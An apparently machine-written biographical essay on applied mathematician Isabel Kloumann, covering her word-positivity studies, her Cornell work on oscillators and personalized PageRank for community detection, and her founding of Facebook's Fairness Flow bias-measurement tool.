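# Isabel Kloumann: From Network Science to Responsible AI at Meta

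## Kloumann's career in outline and the early research on positive words

Isabel Kloumann is an applied mathematician who founded the Fairness team within Responsible AI, an interdisciplinary group at Facebook (later Meta). She studied physics and mathematics at the University of Vermont, finished a doctorate in applied mathematics at Cornell University in 2016, and then joined Facebook.

This outline rests on a few short pages. A University of Vermont news item from March 2014 places Kloumann in the class of 2011 and dates her Goldwater Scholarship, a national award for undergraduates in science, mathematics and engineering, to 2009. An undated profile from the university mentions an honours thesis on the radio emissions of pulsars, which the physicist Joanna Rankin advised, and announces a job as a data scientist at Facebook starting "this fall". The year of her doctorate and the names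 of her two advisers, Steven Strogatz and Jon Kleinberg, come from the entry *Isabel Mette Kloumann* in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of doctorates. An undated speaker biography at PowerToFly is the source for the founding of the Fairness team in 2018 and gives Kloumann's position as Research Science Manager at Meta. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so this is probably her own account.

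Kloumann's later work at Facebook involves three technical terms. A *machine-learning model* is a program that learns from examples to predict or rank something, such as whether a post breaks a rule. A *label* is the answer that someone, often a paid rater, attaches to an example for the model to learn from. *Ground truth* means the answers that researchers treat as correct when they test a method or a rater. Kloumann's first well-known study relied on a great many small judgements by paid strangers, though it trained no model. There was no ground truth to check those judgements against, because there is no established correct answer for how happy a word such as "truck" is.

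### The 2012 study

In 1969 Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna Hypothesis, that human communication leans towards the positive. The evidence for it came from small samples of words. In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) tested it on more than 10,000 words. Kloumann is the first of five authors, and two of the others, Chris Danforth and Peter Dodds, advised her on the work at Vermont.

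They started from four bodies of text: 821 million tweets from September 2008 to March 2010, 3.29 million English books scanned by Google (the oldest from 1520), 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, and the lyrics of 295,000 songs from 1960 to 2007. They took the 5,000 most frequent words from each and merged the four lists, which overlap a good deal, into 10,222 distinct words. The team then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how happy each word made them feel, from 1 (least happy) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (most happy). Workers saw each word on its own. Each word received 50 ratings, which makes 511,100 in all; the total printed in the paper is 501,110, probably a misprint.

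A word's happiness score is the mean of its 50 ratings. "Laughter" scored highest at 8.50 and "terrorist" lowest at 1.30, while "the" scored 4.98 and "it" 5.02. Words above neutral outnumbered words below it in all four corpora. According to Live Science's *English Is an Optimistic Language, Study Suggests*, the team had expected most words to score near neutral, with the rest split equally between positive and negative. The table shows the figures Kloumann and colleagues reported, along with the correlation between a word's happiness and its frequency rank, where rank 1 is the most common word.

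| Corpus | Share of the 5,000 words scoring above 5 | Correlation of happiness with frequency rank |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 72.00% | −0.103 |
| Google Books | 78.80% | −0.013 |
| *New York Times* | 78.38% | −0.044 |
| Song lyrics | 64.14% | −0.081 |

The majorities are large, but the average word is only slightly positive. Judging from the straight lines the authors fitted to their data, it scores about 5.5 in Google Books and about 5.3 in song lyrics, a third to a half of a point above neutral. Counting every word above 5 as positive is also a generous test, since it includes words like "it". With 50 ratings per word and a typical standard deviation of about 1.3 points, each mean has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so many words near 5 could have fallen on the other side. But random error moves words in both directions and could hardly turn an even split into 79 to 21.

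The percentages describe vocabulary rather than running text: "the" counts once, and so does "rainbows".

The last column gives Spearman coefficients, which compare two orderings and run from −1 to 1. All four are negative but tiny, meaning that rarer words are slightly less happy. The Google Books coefficient is not significantly different from zero. Even on Twitter, where the trend is steepest, the fitted line drops by only about 0.4 points between the most common word and the 5,000th. The authors also cut each list into five bands of 1,000 words and compared the distribution of scores in every pair of bands. They found no significant difference at the 1% level in 29 of the 40 comparisons, and a significant difference in the other 11. They call the 29 pairs "matches", which is a little strong for a failure to find a difference.

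Raters disagreed most about profanities, alcohol and tobacco, religion, capitalism and socialism, the Beatles, the iPhone and zombies. An average rating near 5 can therefore mean either that raters felt neutral about a word or that they were divided over it.

### Why the words had to be the common ones

Earlier researchers had mostly used word lists compiled by experts. The standard list, Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), dates from 1999 and has 1,034 words, which its makers chose largely for their emotional and meaningful content. If a compiler tries to include a fair number of both pleasant and unpleasant words, the proportion of positive words on the list reflects that choice rather than a fact about English. Kloumann and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier study that had used the ANEW words and found a stronger link between a word's happiness and its frequency than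 they did. Another study had compared only seven pairs of opposite adjectives.

Picking words by frequency alone means the researcher doesn't choose which ones to study. It also separates two easily confused questions: whether the common vocabulary contains more positive words than negative ones, and whether people use the positive ones more often. The Vermont researchers found that common words were clearly more often positive than negative, but that people used the positive ones "barely" more often.

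A few months earlier, Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer (2011) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Positive words carry less information than negative words*. They took established word lists in English, German and Spanish, confirmed that the lists were emotionally neutral overall, and found that people use the positive words on them more often. The two results may conflict less than they appear to. If people favour positive words across the whole vocabulary, the 5,000 most common words will include a surplus of positive ones, even if positivity varies little with frequency among those 5,000. The Vermont lists stop at rank 5,000, so they cannot be used to test this explanation.

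### From words to tweets and to ten languages

The word scores had first appeared in a companion paper about Twitter, with Kloumann as third of five authors. Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, used them to score 46 billion words in nearly 4.6 billion tweets. Their method is a weighted average. If $h(w_i)$ is the score of word $w_i$ and $f_i$ is the number of times it occurs, the happiness of a text $T$ is

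$$h(T) = \frac{\sum_i h(w_i)\, f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

A text that contained "laughter" once and "greed" (3.06) three times would score 4.42. The calculation leaves out words without a score. The user can also exclude words close to neutral, which makes the measure more sensitive because common words such as "the" and "of" would otherwise dominate the average. The team called the instrument a hedonometer. To check the ratings, they compared them with the ANEW scores, which came from students at the University of Florida, and found a correlation of 0.944. Medical Xpress (2012) reported the main result as a drop in average happiness on Twitter over the previous two years.

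The multi-language study came later, when Kloumann was at Cornell, and she is the ninth of its fourteen authors. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise with 24 corpora in ten languages, including Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian, and paid native speakers for about five million ratings. The median word scored above 5 in every corpus. Scores were also fairly consistent between languages. For words that Google Translate could translate into another language and back unchanged, the correlation between the two languages' scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. Some translations didn't match the meaning raters had in mind. For example, raters took English "lying" to mean telling falsehoods, but it was translated into Spanish as "acostado", lying down.

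### The dispute with Garcia and colleagues

*PNAS* published the ten-language paper in 2015, and Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer objected to it there the same year. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2015) answered them at length in *Reply to Garcia et al*. Kloumann is an author of that reply too, but *PNAS* printed a shorter letter, also titled *Reply to Garcia et al*, whose contributions note lists her among those who analysed data and credits the writing to Dodds and Danforth.

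According to the reply, Garcia and colleagues objected partly to the survey. They looked at function words, the grammatical words that hold sentences together, in a widely used psychological dictionary and expected them to score a neutral 5. The scores varied widely and leaned positive, so they thought the survey might be inflating all the scores and suspected the cartoon faces that marked points on the rating scale. Dodds and colleagues responded by printing the dictionary's function words, which included "greatest" (7.26) and "worst" (2.10). "The" and "to" both scored 4.98, close to neutral.

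Garcia and colleagues also compared the scores with a separate survey of 13,915 English words and found that the Vermont median was 0.28 higher. The reply seems decisive on this point. Most of the gap came from comparing different words, and it shrank to 0.07 for words in both surveys, far too small to account for the positive lean. ANEW, another survey that used cartoon figures, had a median of 5.29, lower than the 5.44 of the supposedly less biased survey.

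The two groups also disagreed about frequency. Garcia and colleagues plotted happiness against the logarithm of a word's frequency, whereas Dodds and colleagues had used its rank. For English Google Books, Garcia and colleagues found a noticeable trend in which more common words tended to be happier, with a Spearman correlation of 0.201. Dodds and colleagues had found a correlation of only 0.013 in size. They spent much of their reply defending rank as the right variable, but a Spearman coefficient depends only on the order of the words, so replacing rank with log frequency cannot change its size. The whole difference must come from the word lists. Garcia and colleagues looked up all 10,222 words of the merged list in Google Books, including "lolz" and "tweeps", which were on the list only because they are common on Twitter. Many of the words that are rare in books had therefore entered the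 list from tweets and songs, where the share of positive words is lower, and that mixture alone could produce a trend.

So the larger correlation is doubtful evidence about English books. But Garcia and colleagues had some reason to object to the wording. Dodds and colleagues called the bias "strongly independent" of frequency in the abstract of the ten-language paper, although three of the four English corpora in the 2012 paper show a small but statistically significant dependence. Dodds and colleagues replied, correctly, that they had never claimed perfect independence and had described the departures in detail.

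### What isolated words can show about language in use

None of this addresses the more basic worry that people do not talk in isolated words. In the phrase "no laughter", "no" scores 3.48 and "laughter" 8.50, so the formula gives 5.99, which is clearly positive. To trace the emotional course of novels, Dodds and colleagues used a setting that discards every word scoring between 3 and 7. This setting removes "no" and raises the phrase's score to 8.50. For *Moby Dick*, the team removed "cried", which in Melville usually means speaking loudly, and "Coffin", which is a surname.

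They respond that such errors matter little in a large text, and that on Twitter a word's score correlates well with the scores of the words around it. They also wrote in the ten-language paper that the bias "in no way asserts all natural texts will skew positive". The 2012 paper was less careful, concluding that "in our stories and writings we tend toward prosocial communication". That does not follow from ratings of single words, since people can use "love" and "win" to gloat.

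The linguistics blog Languages of the World criticized the project twice. *Is language a vehicle for happiness?* (2011) treated the English study as the work of outsiders "trying to 'do linguistics'". The longer *More on "language as a vehicle for happiness"* (2015) complained that the researchers equated language with words, and that ten languages, six of them Indo-European, are a poor basis for the word "universal". It also argued that the data concern the psychology of speakers, not how language works. The criticism of the sample is fair. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, a later survey of 24,000 Dutch words, also found a positivity bias. Dutch was not one of the original ten languages, but it is also Indo-European and closely related to English and German.

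A more practical test is whether the scores track how people feel. Dodds and colleagues cited strong correlations between their Twitter measure and Gallup well-being polls for American states and cities. But *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, which compared several such methods using tweets from US counties, found a correlation of −0.07, close to zero, between the Vermont word scores and Gallup's measure of happiness. A few very common words, including "lol", "love", "good" and some pronouns, made up about a fifth of the positive signal, and counties that used them more tended to be poorer and to report lower well-being. Removing those words raised the correlation to 0.16, which is still weak. This shows a limit to the argument that errors cancel out in large texts. The formula weights each word by how often it occurs, so a few misleading common words can outweigh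 thousands of sound ratings.

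## Doctoral research at Cornell on finding hidden community members

Kloumann earned a doctorate at Cornell's Center for Applied Mathematics, advised by Steven Strogatz and Jon Kleinberg. With Strogatz, a mathematician known for work on synchronization, Kloumann wrote a paper on coupled oscillators. With Kleinberg, a computer scientist who studies networks, Kloumann studied how to find the members of a community. Johan Ugander, another former doctoral student of Kleinberg's, who joined the Stanford faculty in 2015, co-wrote the second of the community papers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists the thesis as *Behaviors, Interactions, And Communities In Networks*.

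Kloumann also worked on side projects. The online publication list *Isabel M. Kloumann* includes a 2016 conference paper that compared research problems with Olympiad questions on Polymath, a site where people work together on hard mathematical problems. But the work on networks and communities led to the job at Facebook, according to the University of Vermont profile.

### Oscillators that attract and repel

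A network consists of *nodes* and the *links* between them. In Kloumann, Lizarraga and Strogatz (2013), *Phase diagram for the Kuramoto model with van Hemmen interactions*, the nodes are oscillators, which move repeatedly through a cycle, and each is linked to every other. Oscillator $i$ has a phase $\theta_i$, which is its position in the cycle, and a natural speed $\omega_i$. At any moment its actual speed is $\omega_i$ plus a pull from each of the others. The pull from oscillator $j$ is the coupling strength $K_{ij}$ times the sine of the difference between the two phases, so it is zero when the two are in step.

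If $K_{ij}$ is positive, oscillator $j$ pulls $i$ towards its phase, and if it is negative, $j$ pushes $i$ away. When all the couplings are positive and strong enough, many oscillators synchronize. Physicists had wondered what happens when some pairs attract and others repel. One possibility was an "oscillator glass", analogous to a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms freeze in a disordered pattern because the forces on them conflict.

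The paper takes one of the earliest models proposed for such a glass. Each oscillator gets two random signs, $\xi_i$ and $\eta_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$. In a population of $N$ oscillators, the coupling between two of them is

$$K_{ij} = \frac{K_0 + K_1 s_{ij}}{N}$$

where $s_{ij}$, the sum of the products $\xi_i\eta_j$ and $\eta_i\xi_j$, is 2, 0 or −2.

$K_0$ is an attraction common to all pairs. $K_1$ sets the strength of the random part, which adds to the attraction for some pairs, subtracts from it for others and cancels out for the rest. The team used a mathematical shortcut that Ott and Antonsen published in 2008 to replace a huge population with four "giant oscillators", one for each combination of signs, and solve for the steady states exactly.

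The oscillators can be in four states. If both couplings are below 2 (in units set by the spread of natural speeds), the oscillators stay out of step. If $K_0$ is above 2 and larger than $K_1$, those with mid-range speeds lock together. If $K_1$ dominates, half of the mid-range oscillators split into two groups on opposite sides of the cycle, and the other half remain out of step. A mixed state lies between these last two. At $K_1 = 4$, for example, the opposed groups persist until $K_0$ reaches about 2.67, the mixed state runs from there to 4, and ordinary locking occurs above 4.

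Bonilla and colleagues had already found the four states in a noisier version of the model, so the team's new contribution was to find their exact boundaries. The team could not prove that the mixed state is stable, so they checked it numerically. Two of the states are glassy by one standard measure, but the model is mostly unlike a glass because it lacks the slow relaxation and the huge number of nearly stable arrangements that physicists expect of one.

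In this model, the signs define the groups, and the mathematics is used to predict their behavior. Kloumann's work with Kleinberg instead tried to find hidden groups from visible links.

### Finding a community from a few members

Suppose a researcher knows ten members of a social group and has a map of who is friends with whom. *Seed set expansion* is the task of using those ten members, called *seeds*, to find the rest of the group. The same problem comes up when someone wants more web pages like a handful of examples, or when a social network suggests people to add to a list a user has started.

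Most of the popular methods rely on a *random walk*, which starts at a seed, follows one of its links at random, and repeats from the node it reaches. The landing probability $r_k^v$ is the chance that the walk is at node $v$ after exactly $k$ steps. If the seed has four friends, each has $r_1 = 1/4$ and everyone else has $r_1 = 0$. Members of a close-knit community tend to have high landing probabilities because walks that start inside it often stay there for a while.

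Kloumann and Kleinberg compared many of these methods on real data in *Community membership identification from small seed sets*, which they presented in 2014 at KDD, a conference on data mining. Ugander (2016) summarized the results in *A Random Walk Around The Block*, a talk at Google. Kloumann and Kleinberg picked small seed sets uniformly at random and measured each method's recall, the share of true members it had found after returning its first 10 nodes, its first 100, and so on. Broadly, the best method was *personalized PageRank*, an adaptation of Google's original method for ranking web pages. It scores each node by its landing probabilities, giving less weight to longer walks.

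Walks of up to four steps did about as well as walks of unlimited length, which is useful in practice because a short walk explores only part of a large network. Random seeds are convenient for a fair comparison, but someone choosing examples by hand is more likely to name prominent members or people they know.

### Where the weights come from

A good record on data does not explain why the method works. Kloumann, Ugander and Kleinberg (2017), in *Block Models and Personalized PageRank*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS*, looked for the explanation. They began by writing the competing methods in one form:

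$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} w_k\, r_k^v$$

Personalized PageRank sets $w_k = \alpha^k$ for some $\alpha$, usually between 0 and 1. This describes a walker who continues with probability $\alpha$ at each step and otherwise returns to the seeds. The heat kernel, an alternative whose form comes from the physics of heat flow, sets $w_k$ in proportion to $t^k/k!$. There were arguments for both, but none showed that either set of weights was the right one for finding the rest of a community, so the choices looked arbitrary.

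Determining which weights are right requires a network where the correct answer is known. Kloumann and her coauthors used the *stochastic block model*, which generates random networks in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends on their groups. In the simplest case, there are two groups of $N$ nodes each. Two nodes are linked with probability $p_{in}$ if they are in the same group and $p_{out}$ if they are in different groups. Whoever generates the network assigns the groups, so every node's true group is known.

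Now start at a seed in the first group. Let $A_k$ be the expected number of $k$-step walks that end in the seed's own group, and $B_k$ the number that end in the other one. A walk that ends in the first group was, one step earlier, either already there or in the other group, so

$$A_k = N(p_{in}A_{k-1} + p_{out}B_{k-1}), \qquad B_k = N(p_{out}A_{k-1} + p_{in}B_{k-1})$$

with $A_0 = 1$ and $B_0 = 0$. Adding the two equations shows that the total number of walks grows by a factor of $N(p_{in}+p_{out})$ at every step. Subtracting them shows that the surplus in the seed's own group grows by only $N(p_{in}-p_{out})$. After $k$ steps, the surplus as a share of the total is therefore

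$$\frac{A_k - B_k}{A_k + B_k} = \left(\frac{p_{in}-p_{out}}{p_{in}+p_{out}}\right)^k$$

Divided by $N$, this is the gap between the average landing probability of a node in the seed's group and that of a node in the other group. A natural rule is to weight each walk length by the size of this gap, so that lengths which separate the groups well count for more. In geometric terms, the rule treats a node's landing probabilities as coordinates and ranks nodes along the line that joins the centres of the two groups. The weights it produces are those of personalized PageRank, with

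$$\alpha = \frac{p_{in}-p_{out}}{p_{in}+p_{out}}$$

An actual random network is harder to analyze than the averages because walks can go back over the same links, so the counts at different lengths are not independent. The proof handles this by showing that in a large enough network, every node has close to its expected number of links to each group, and the small errors do not grow too large over a fixed number of steps.

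So $\alpha$ measures how sharply the groups are divided. When few links cross between groups, a walk stays in its starting group for a long time, so long walks remain informative and $\alpha$ is close to 1. When the groups barely differ, a walk's position soon stops depending on where it began, and $\alpha$ is close to 0. One sentence in the preprint has this reversed, with $\alpha$ near 0 described as best for very strong groups. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts both the formula and an example in the appendix, where an $\alpha$ of 0.7 goes with link probabilities of 0.6 inside groups and 0.1 between them.

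The formula also covers networks where links between groups are more common than links within them, such as a network of buyers and sellers. In that case, $\alpha$ is negative and the weights alternate in sign, because a walk from a buyer reaches mostly sellers after one step and mostly buyers after two.

With more than two identical groups, the result is still personalized PageRank, with a smaller $\alpha$. For groups that differ in size and density, a similar recurrence gives the weights, but they need not be powers of a single number. The team compared these predictions with 1,000 simulated networks, each with 2,048 nodes in four unequal blocks, and found near-perfect agreement.

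### Scoring two nodes

One of the settings in the paper is $p_{in} = 0.3$ and $p_{out} = 0.2$, which gives $\alpha = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ and weights of 0.2, 0.04 and 0.008 for one, two and three steps. In this example, each group has 64 nodes and, for simplicity, every node has exactly 32 links. Of two invented nodes, X is linked to the seed and shares 7 neighbours with it, while Y is not linked to the seed but shares 12 neighbours with it.

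| | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node X | 0.03125 | 0.00684 | 0.008 | 0.00659 |
| Node Y | 0 | 0.01172 | 0.008 | 0.00053 |

The one-step figure for X is 1/32, and the two-step figures are the number of shared neighbours divided by 32 × 32. The three-step figures are made up. X's score is about twelve times Y's, and nearly all of X's score comes from its direct link to the seed. With these weights and equal numbers of links, every neighbour of the seed outranks every non-neighbour, however many neighbours the non-neighbour shares with the seed.

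That uses the evidence poorly. A seed in this network can expect about 19 links to its own group and 13 to the other, so around two in five of the nodes at the top of the list would be wrong. One-step landing probabilities are very noisy because a node either has the link or doesn't, even though the average gap between the groups is largest at one step.

### Allowing for noise

Kloumann and colleagues saw the same thing in their simulations, where the one-step probabilities varied much more than those for longer walks. They also knew that different lengths overlap: a node with a high two-step probability tends to have a high three-step one, so the second figure partly repeats the first. The statistician Ronald Fisher had worked out how to deal with both problems in the 1930s. If $a$ and $b$ are the average landing probabilities of the two groups, and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the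 probabilities vary and how they vary together, then the weights become

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(a-b)$$

Personalized PageRank is what remains if one assumes that all walk lengths are equally noisy and unrelated to one another.

In the invented network, a rough calculation that corrects only for the variances gives a two-step probability about five times the weight of a one-step probability, while personalized PageRank gives it a fifth of the weight. With the first weighting, X scores only about 9% higher than Y, and Y would have scored higher than X if it had shared 14 neighbours with the seed.

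Kloumann and her coauthors called this method Lin-SBMRank. A second version, Quad-SBMRank, gives each group its own matrix and adds squared terms to the score. They estimated the matrices by generating many networks from the model. They used only the first six steps because the probabilities for longer walks become almost interchangeable, which makes the calculation unstable.

They tested the methods on simulated networks of 128 nodes, in two groups of 64. They compared them with belief propagation, a slower method that assigns all the nodes to groups jointly by repeatedly updating each node's group probabilities from those of its neighbours. In very large networks, there is a point at which the groups become so hard to tell apart that no method can do better than guessing. Both new methods kept finding the groups up to about the same level of difficulty as belief propagation, and did slightly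 better than it just past that point. Personalized PageRank and the heat kernel performed poorly by comparison. In the tests of recall from a single seed, the linear and quadratic versions performed nearly identically, so most of the benefit came from correcting the weights.

The slight win over belief propagation deserves little weight, because the team ran a version that relies on approximations meant for networks with few links per node, and these networks were denser. The paper gives an average of 16 links per node, an eighth of the network, but the link probabilities it lists for the recall tests imply 32, or a quarter. The gap between the new methods and personalized PageRank is more convincing, because it is large and theory predicts it. It also limits what the main theorem means. Lin-SBMRank is also linear and beat personalized PageRank, so personalized PageRank is not the best linear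 score for a block model.

All of this evidence comes from networks that the researchers generated from the same model their methods assume. Real communities overlap, vary in size and contain a few people with enormous numbers of friends. The 2017 paper has no test on real data, so it doesn't show that the new methods would have performed best in the 2014 comparison. The methods also need known or estimated link probabilities, and the paper's estimator assumes that the group sizes are already known. A bad guess can lead to quite poor results, as it did when the researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 0.7 for networks with quite different link probabilities.

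The theorem also assumes that $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ stay fixed as the network grows, so if the network doubles in size, everyone's number of links doubles too, which isn't how friendship works. The authors said it was unclear whether a similar result holds for sparse networks, where the number of links per node stays small.

### What others did with it

The slides for Ugander's talk at Google in August 2016 already listed Kloumann under Facebook. Chen, Zhang and Rohe (2019), in *Targeted sampling from massive block model graphs with personalized PageRank*, extended the theoretical result to block models in which members of the same group can have very different numbers of links, addressing one of the less realistic features of the original. They also tried the method on Twitter's friendship graph through the company's public interface. Adjusting the scores for each node's number of links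 kept the results close to the seed, while the unadjusted scores ranged more widely, and they concluded that the two versions complement each other.

Also in 2019, theorists studied networks of finite size, whereas the 2017 proof gives only the limit for very large ones. They found that, as walks get longer, landing probabilities lose predictive power much more slowly than the earlier result had suggested. They proposed weights that increase over the first few steps, which no positive $\alpha$ below 1 can produce, and these outperformed other versions of PageRank on both simulated and real networks. The rough calculation for X and Y is consistent with this result. Later work on directed networks, where links run one way, made it possible to estimate how often the method will misclassify a node for a given number of seeds.

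Personalized PageRank is still widely used. *Measuring vaccination coverage and concerns of vaccine holdouts from web search logs* started with search queries that were plainly from people looking for a COVID-19 vaccine and used the method to find candidate web pages that signal the same intent. In cancer research, *Mutations in tumor signaling, metastases, and synthetic lethality establish distinct patterns* used it to rank genes by their closeness to known seed genes in a network of interacting proteins.

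The cancer researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.85, following standard practice, and checked how much the rankings changed for values from 0.70 to 0.95. The formula for two equal groups gives 0.85 when links inside a group are about 12 times as likely as links between groups, and 0.70 when they are nearly 6 times as likely. Protein networks don't follow this two-group model, so the formula can't show that 0.85 is wrong for them. But if their communities are weakly separated, the right value could be well below 0.70.

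## Roles at Facebook and Meta, from the first fairness work to the present

Kloumann worked with Facebook's data before joining the company. *The Lifecycles of Apps in a Social Ecosystem* (2015) used more than five years of Facebook's logs to study how apps gain and lose users. The paper lists Kloumann and Kleinberg at Cornell and their co-authors, Lada Adamic and Shaomei Wu, at Facebook.

### The life cycles of apps

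Facebook Login lets people sign in to other companies' apps and websites with their Facebook account, so its logs are a rough record of who used which app on which day. The main data set covered 2,319 popular apps and about 1.4 billion users from January 2009 to June 2014, with the users' identities removed.

The team first asked how much an app's users cluster among friends. They defined an app's *popularity* as the chance that a random Facebook user has adopted it, and its *sociality* as the chance that a user with at least one friend on the app has adopted it. If friendship made no difference, the two numbers would be equal. They were equal for almost no app, and even the least social apps showed some clustering.

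Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether people are more likely to join something when the friends who already belong to it know each other. They were more likely to on the blogging site LiveJournal, but a study of Facebook's email invitations, which Ugander and Kleinberg had worked on, found the opposite. Kloumann and colleagues checked 600 apps and found both patterns in roughly equal proportions. An app's pattern for people with two friends on it nearly always held for people with three. The earlier studies therefore need not conflict, since the answer depends on what people are being invited to join.

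Nationality was also linked to adoption. The team looked at people who had exactly one friend on an app and whose nationality was uncommon among its users. In 75% of apps, these people adopted the app more often if the friend shared their nationality than if the friend belonged to the app's largest national group. The friend's age made no visible difference. All of these findings are correlations, and researchers cannot use logs like these to separate a friend's influence from tastes the two already shared.

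The next question was how long people stay. The simplest model assumes that the same fraction of the remaining users leaves every day, but it predicted too few long-term users. The team therefore let the rate of leaving fall with time, as $x_a/t^a$, where $t$ is the number of days since a person's first login. If $n(t)$ is the number of users left after $t$ days, the share of the original group that remains is

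$$\frac{n(t)}{n(0)} = e^{-x_a t^{1-a}/(1-a)}$$

If $a$ is 0.5, a user who is still there on day 100 leaves at a tenth of the day-1 rate.

Finally, they tried to predict which apps would last. They counted an app as a success if in June 2014 it still had more than half the active users it had a year earlier. About half of the apps succeeded, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They made the predictions with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

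| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past numbers of users and their growth | 71% |
| Users' country, age, gender and activity on Facebook | 66% |
| How quickly users stopped coming back | 61% |
| Friendships among users | 60% |
| Everything together | 73% |

An app's history was the best predictor of its future, and adding the rest of the data improved the prediction by only two points. Friendship data did worst, which is notable for a study by network scientists. Apps whose users were unusually clustered were slightly less likely to last, probably because they tended to be small niche products. The team also tried an epidemic model, which treats an app as something people catch, recover from and catch again. It converged acceptably for only 1,100 of the apps, and for those it was less useful for prediction than the retention data.

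In a second test, the model predicted which of two apps of similar size would do better, and its accuracy rose to 75% for pairs that ended up far apart. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work in a real forecast, because nobody would know in advance which pairs will diverge. Also, an app that dropped Facebook Login would vanish from the logs even if it were thriving, which might account for some of the near-total collapses the team saw among very popular apps.

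### Joining Facebook and the start of the fairness work

The exact date is unclear, but Kloumann most likely joined Facebook in the autumn of 2016, given the "this fall" in the University of Vermont profile and the Facebook affiliation on Ugander's slides from that August.

The journalist Karen Hao reports in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021) that Kloumann worked in the company's core data science team before becoming a founding member of the Society and AI Lab, or SAIL. Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, had asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to form a group to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The group began in April 2018 with five people from different parts of Facebook. Kloumann brought an early version of what became Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias in machine-learning models.

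The timing suggests that Kloumann's tool was not a response to the scandal that led to SAIL. In March 2018, the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. By the beginning of May, Facebook had already tried the tool on a product, so some of the work had probably started before the news broke. But the scandal gave the company a strong reason to talk about the work.

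### The F8 talk

Kloumann presented Fairness Flow on 2 May 2018, the second day of F8, Facebook's annual conference for developers. Facebook's *F8 2018 Day 2 Keynote* (2018) featured Schroepfer and other company leaders. According to The Ringer, the second day was normally for distant ambitions. A year earlier, Facebook had used it to talk about connecting brains to computers. Mark Zuckerberg had testified before Congress only weeks before the 2018 conference, and on its first day he spent almost as much time on the company's privacy failures as on new features.

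Kloumann compared building an AI system to raising a child, saying that both need a strong set of values. "We have to decide: 'How should this AI treat people?'" Kloumann told the audience, adding that Facebook had to support people without compromising their privacy. According to *And on second day of F8 Facebook said* (2018), a reposted HubSpot article, the argument for a measuring tool was roughly that people have biases they are not aware of, that machines can pick up the same biases from the data people supply, and that a company building such machines therefore needs standards for them and a way to check the results.

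That is a reason to check, and it leaves Kloumann's own question mostly unanswered. A tool can show that job recommendations are worse for one group than for another, but someone still has to decide what "worse" means and which differences are unfair.

Facebook had first tried the tool on job recommendations. Kloumann said the aim was to make sure that these "weren't biased against some groups over others", according to Madhyamam's *Facebook focuses on making AI fair*, which took the quote from the technology site CNET. The Ringer described the product as Facebook's own internal job board. Quartz, citing a company spokesperson, described it as an algorithm that matched job seekers with companies looking to hire. Quartz's version is more likely to be right because it specifies what the algorithm did and cites a source inside the company, while The Ringer may have misunderstood a passing phrase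 in the talk.

Quartz also gave the most detail about the test. The team examined how diverse the training data was and how good the recommendations were for men, for women, and for people over and under 40. US federal law protects workers from age discrimination starting at 40, which may explain the choice of that age. Quartz wrote that the tool could reportedly detect racial bias too, but this test grouped people only by gender and age. Facebook did not say whether it had found any bias or changed anything as a result, so the test shows that the tool was in use but not that it made recommendations fairer.

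Kloumann said Facebook had built Fairness Flow into its internal machine-learning platform, so that any engineer could use it, and was working to extend it to "every product that we build". The spokesperson was more cautious, telling Quartz that the tool was at an early stage and that the team was discussing further uses with other groups. The two accounts are compatible, since engineers might not use a tool just because it was available. Hao reported that by September 2018 Facebook had thousands of models running and had measured almost none of them for bias.

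### What Brookings said

The spokesperson also told Quartz that Facebook had developed the tool with Stanford, the Center for Social Media Responsibility, the Brookings Institution and the Better Business Bureau's Institute for Marketplace Trust. But Brookings, a Washington think tank, said it had invited Facebook to a series of roundtables for a forthcoming paper on algorithmic bias and had not worked specifically on the tool. The Institute for Marketplace Trust, which Facebook partly funded, said many calls and emails with the company had followed the roundtables. Facebook's spokesperson then confirmed that ideas from the roundtables had influenced the tool's design.

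Facebook later used milder language. In *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI that works better* (2021), Kloumann and a colleague wrote that the tool had launched "after consulting with experts" at the same four organizations. In Brookings's case, this claim is easier to defend than the 2018 version. Facebook's staff could well have taken useful advice from a roundtable, but hosting it would not make Brookings a co-developer or mean that it had examined or endorsed the finished tool.

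### From five people to Responsible AI

SAIL's early plans went beyond measuring bias. According to Hao, one proposal was to identify comments that expressed extreme views and hide them unless readers chose to reveal them. The team expected to write guidelines for product teams and hoped eventually to have the power to stop projects that broke them. But former employees told Hao that it was hard to get money or support for work that did not help Facebook grow, and many of the ideas were never carried out.

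That changed in the autumn of 2018. At the end of August, Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that Facebook and other technology companies suppressed conservative voices. On 20 September, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's creation and asked about bias in the models that moderate content. After the meeting, bias became Quiñonero's top priority, and he had more money and a bigger team to build on Kloumann's tool.

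Hao concluded that the company had narrowed the team's work to protect its growth and head off regulation. Facebook denied this, and a spokesperson said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". There is stronger evidence that leadership pressed the team than there is for the motive Hao described. Rachad Alao, who became the team's engineering director in 2019, told Hao on the record that leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work. Whatever the motive, Kloumann's project went from one of several ideas to the centre of the group's work within about five months.

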